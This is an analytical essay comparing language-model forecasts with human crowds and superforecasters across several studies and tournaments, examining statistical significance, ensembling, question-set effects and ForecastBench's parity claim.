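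The calibration index is weak evidence about the ensemble because there were so few questions. If the ensemble's 31 forecasts fell into five bins of about six questions each, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get an index of about 0.04 by chance. A good index also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Falcon-180B had the best index but an unimpressive Brier score of 0.21, while GPT-4 had a middling index and the best Brier score. GPT-4 must have been better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, which matters as much as calibration.

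### Showing the models the human forecast

The paper's second study tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could use the human crowd's forecasts to improve their own. Schoenegger and colleagues used the same 31 questions but a longer prompt, built on ten principles from Tetlock's work on superforecasting. Each model first gave a range, such as 40% to 55%, and the team scored the midpoint. They then gave it the human median and asked it to revise its forecast as appropriate. They ran this three times per question with each model.

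GPT-4's average Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 (p = 0.003) and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15 (p < 0.001). When the human median fell inside a model's range, the model narrowed the range. The further a model's first forecast was from the human median, the more the model changed it, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2.

The models could have produced these results without judging when the crowd was likely to be right. A model that always moved a fixed fraction of the way towards any number it was given would show the same correlation, and would improve whenever that number was accurate. The prompt also encouraged deference by stating that a single forecaster rarely beats a crowd, although it warned against relying on the crowd too much.

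Schoenegger and colleagues compared the revised forecasts with a simple average of the model's first forecast and the human median. The average did better for both models, scoring about 0.12 (p = 0.011 for GPT-4 and p = 0.001 for Claude 2). Those p-values are too small, because the test treats three runs on the same question as independent. If the three runs had always agreed, the t-values would fall from 2.6 and 3.5 to about 1.5 and 2.0, and neither result would be clearly significant. Still, there is no sign that the models' reasoning about the human forecast improved on simple averaging.

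The scores in this study can't be compared with those of the twelve-model test. The team had to wait for Metaculus to reveal each human median and then recorded it up to 48 hours later, when forecasters had had more time to learn and react to one another. This median was therefore probably more accurate than the one used in the twelve-model test. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the simple average with the models' revised forecasts but not with the later human median on its own, so the study doesn't show whether adding a model's forecast improves on the human crowd.

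## What changed between the two results, and what larger tests show

The two studies reached opposite verdicts within four months, but the machine forecasts had the same average score in both.

| | July to October 2023 | October 2023 to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary questions | 23 | 31 |
| Machine forecast | GPT-4, asked once | Median of twelve models, each asked three times |
| Machine score (SD) | 0.20 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |
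| Human crowd's score (SD) | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.19 (0.19) |
| GPT-4 alone (SD) | 0.20 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.11) |

The gap between the language models and the human crowd shrank from 0.13 to 0.01 because the human crowd did worse. If the second crowd had scored 0.07 like the first, the ensemble would have lost as clearly as GPT-4 did.

Progress in AI can't explain the difference between the two results. The tournaments ran in consecutive quarters, and when OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo on November 6, Schoenegger and colleagues switched to the "Classic" option to keep the older GPT-4. Claude 2 moved to version 2.1 partway through, but one model in twelve has little effect on a median.

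### How much could be chance

The calculations here use the published averages and SDs, which are rounded, and treat the questions as independent.

The same score of 0.20 counted as no better than guessing in the first study and as significantly better in the second. The standard error fell from 0.18 / √23 ≈ 0.038 to 0.12 / √31 ≈ 0.022, so a lead of 0.05 over the 50% baseline went from 1.3 standard errors to 2.3. The smaller standard deviation contributed more to this change than the extra questions did. With 31 questions and the old standard deviation, the lead would have been only 1.5 standard errors. The ensemble was no more accurate on average than GPT-4 had been, but its scores varied less, partly because the median of thirty or so answers is rarely extreme.

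In the second tournament, GPT-4 alone would have passed the same test easily (t ≈ −5.1), but the human crowd would have failed it. If the 2023 result shows that GPT-4 was guessing, then the human crowd was also guessing a few months later.

To compare one forecaster's scores across the two tournaments, divide the change by its standard error:

- Human crowd: 0.12 / √(0.08²/23 + 0.19²/31) ≈ 0.12 / 0.038 ≈ 3.2
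- GPT-4 alone: 0.05 / √(0.18²/23 + 0.11²/31) ≈ 0.05 / 0.042 ≈ 1.2

GPT-4's improvement could easily be due to chance, but the human crowd's decline is probably too large for that. The test of the decline slightly overstates the evidence, because it was chosen after seeing the scores. The crowd's two big misses, on the Supreme Court and the Red Sea, account for only about a third of the decline.

A harder set of questions would normally have made GPT-4 less accurate too, but it went from 0.13 behind the human crowd to 0.04 ahead. Either the second set was harder for people in particular, or it was harder for everyone and GPT-4 was lucky. Fifty-four questions are too few to tell which.

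### Which differences between the studies mattered

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a larger test from the same period, with 914 questions from Metaculus and four other platforms. All the questions opened in June 2023 or later, after the main models' training data ended. They ran the test as a backtest, with up to five simulated forecast dates for each question.

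The human crowd's score depended heavily on the source of the questions. It was 0.104 on the 275 Metaculus questions and 0.200 on the 297 from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money and the price serves as the forecast. Compared with 0.104, the Metaculus crowd did unusually well in Schoenegger's first study and unusually badly in the second. If it had scored about 0.10 both times, the language models would have trailed by about 0.10 in each tournament, and both papers would probably have reported a human lead.

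Timing could explain part of the difference, but its effect looks too small to explain most of it. In the second study, the models forecast within two days of a question opening. Schoenegger and Park don't report how long their questions had been open, and a crowd that has had longer to follow the news should be more accurate. When Halawi and colleagues counted only the earlier forecast dates, the crowd's score worsened from 0.149 to 0.162. That is a change of about 0.01, compared with a difference of 0.12 between the two tournaments. The second study also sometimes recorded the human median a day later than the first study's method would have, which would have favoured the humans.

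The other differences affect only the machine forecasts, so they can't explain why the human score changed, but they may have contributed to GPT-4's improvement. For example, taking the median of three answers removes some randomness. In their second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers individually on the same 31 questions, and its average score was 0.17 rather than 0.15, though the prompt was also different.

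The main prompt had also changed slightly, with new instructions to work step by step and make sure that the written reasons informed the forecast. Such changes probably matter little for a strong model. In tests by Halawi and colleagues without news articles, the newer GPT-4 scored 0.206 with the reasoning prompt they had chosen as the best of 15, and 0.208 with a simple request for a number. But an odd prompt can make forecasts much worse. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. It scored about 0.20, compared with 0.135 when asked directly.

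### GPT-4 with and without the news

Results on the 914 questions also show that GPT-4 alone can slightly beat the 50% baseline, which the 2023 tournament left unsettled. The older version scored 0.219 without access to news, nearly five standard errors better than the baseline's 0.25, and the newer version scored 0.208. Both were far behind the human crowd's 0.149, and most of the other models Halawi and colleagues tested were close to 0.25 or worse.

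They then built a system around GPT-4. It broke each question into sub-questions, searched for news articles published before the simulated forecast date, discarded irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. The newer GPT-4 read the 15 most relevant summaries and made three forecasts with different prompts. A version of the older GPT-4, which they had trained further on examples of successful forecasts, made three more. The system combined the six with a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the influence of extreme values.

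This system scored 0.179, closing about half the gap between GPT-4 alone and the crowd. Most of the gain came from recent news. The system scored 0.206 with neither news nor the extra training and 0.186 with news alone, so news closed about a third of the gap. This supports Schoenegger and Park's suggestion that old training data held GPT-4 back in 2023, but leaves most of the crowd's lead unexplained.

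The remaining gap depended on how sure the crowd was. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, as it was about half the time, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240, neither much better than always guessing 50%. The crowd gained its lead on the other half, where people were confident and usually right, while the system rarely gave very low probabilities. A system can therefore tie with a human crowd on one set of questions and lose badly on another with the same skill. The 2023 tournament was a particularly bad set for a cautious model because the crowd was almost always on the right side of 50%.

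Later models did better with similar help. Lu gave twelve models news summaries for 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024, and o3 scored best at 0.135. Lu compares the models with the human crowd in Halawi and colleagues' study, which scored 0.149, and describes the best models as ostensibly surpassing it. But that crowd answered different questions, and Lu acknowledges that scores from different question sets aren't directly comparable. On only the Metaculus questions in Halawi's study, the crowd scored 0.104, better than o3. Expert forecasters did significantly better than the models on questions that Metaculus also paid the experts to answer, and this is the better evidence in Lu's study.

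### Whether a crowd of models beats its best member

GPT-4 alone scored better than the twelve-model ensemble, but the difference was not significant with 31 questions. Larger tests have generally found little benefit from simply adding models. In the test by Halawi and colleagues, a trimmed mean of forecasts from several models without access to news scored 0.208, the same as the best single model. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the trimmed mean scored 0.224, worse than the best model's 0.209.

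Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested this directly with 15 models and 254 questions from Manifold. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They were given only a statement to judge and a date, without web search or background text. On the main set of 208 questions, the median of the ten larger models scored 0.275 and the best single model scored 0.273.

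Some of those 208 questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been trained on the answers. Douven therefore ran the main comparison on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. The median of all 15 models scored 0.343 on these and the mean scored 0.313, both much worse than answering 50% to every question.

Douven also used 160 earlier questions to fit two formulas for combining the models' forecasts. A logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat every individual model. Nine of the 15 weights in the regression were negative, so a higher probability from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. Douven's explanation is that the formulas exploit differences in the models' errors, as a good method of combining human forecasts would.

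That may be partly right, but most of the improvement could have come from caution. The regression beat the median by 0.102, and answering 50% to every question would have beaten the median by 0.093. Douven also reports that a cautious formula, which used only the difference between two models' forecasts, scored 0.243, almost as good as the regression. This formula gives exactly 50% whenever the two models agree and never goes below 27% or above 73%. The learned methods did pick up some real information, since they gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one about 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

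The models were also far behind the people trading on Manifold. Douven compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended, so the traders had no later news than the model did. The models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. To reconcile this with the silicon-crowd result, Douven argues that a market is harder to match than a panel of volunteers forecasting at one time, because informed traders bet repeatedly and react to one another. That argument doesn't explain the 2023 study, in which volunteers on Metaculus beat GPT-4 by a wide margin. A simpler explanation is that the models scored poorly here because they lacked background text, and that the earlier tie occurred because the human crowd scored unusually badly.

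Metaculus' tournaments for AI bots (automated forecasting systems) test much better forecasters. In summer 2026, according to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters, while a team of only the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind. Teams of 30 or more bots all did worse than the ten best. The quality of the members evidently mattered more than their number, which is also the most likely reason GPT-4 did better without the other eleven models.

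### Machines and the best human forecasters in 2026

The professionals in the Metaculus series answer the same questions as the bots and are a stronger comparison group than the open crowd in Schoenegger's studies. A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Significant human lead |
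|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is better evidence of a near-tie than the silicon-crowd study. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with either team being ahead by up to about 6 points. That range would rule out deficits as large as those of early 2025.

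Individually, the best people still did better than the best bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The spring round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus.

In the spring 2026 tournament open to the public, one of Metaculus' own bots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such results, notes that it was also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so it beat most people who signed up but not most of the committed ones. More elaborate systems did better. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that on August 20 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament, including first.

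The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated figures, such as share prices or economic statistics, and its market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster forecast. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and a test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. It was also one of the first to rank above them on market questions. Cassi's system searches for recent information and, like the silicon crowd, combines forecasts from several models.

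The institute claimed only parity, not superiority, and listed a serious weakness in the comparison. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Newer AI systems answer different questions, so the institute statistically adjusts scores for difficulty to put everyone on one scale. The comparison depends heavily on that adjustment, because the two Schoenegger tournaments show how much human scores can vary between question sets.

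Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, made this one of its objections. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters had warned that the 2024 baseline and the many data-heavy questions would favour an early AI win. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that even some market questions are really data look-ups, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It writes that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data to look up.

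Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but independent evidence supports its objection about copying. ForecastBench has shown some models the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model that repeats an accurate price will score well without forecasting anything itself. *The copier line*, a forum post analysing 423,396 resolved market forecasts, found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries were significantly less accurate than the market price. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. The experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2 saw the human median had raised the same doubt on a small scale.

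The copying objection applies much less to dataset questions, where 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard. But these questions most favour systems that can look up many figures quickly. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would replace the outdated baseline. To find out how much the systems add to the market price, it would also have to test them without showing them that price.
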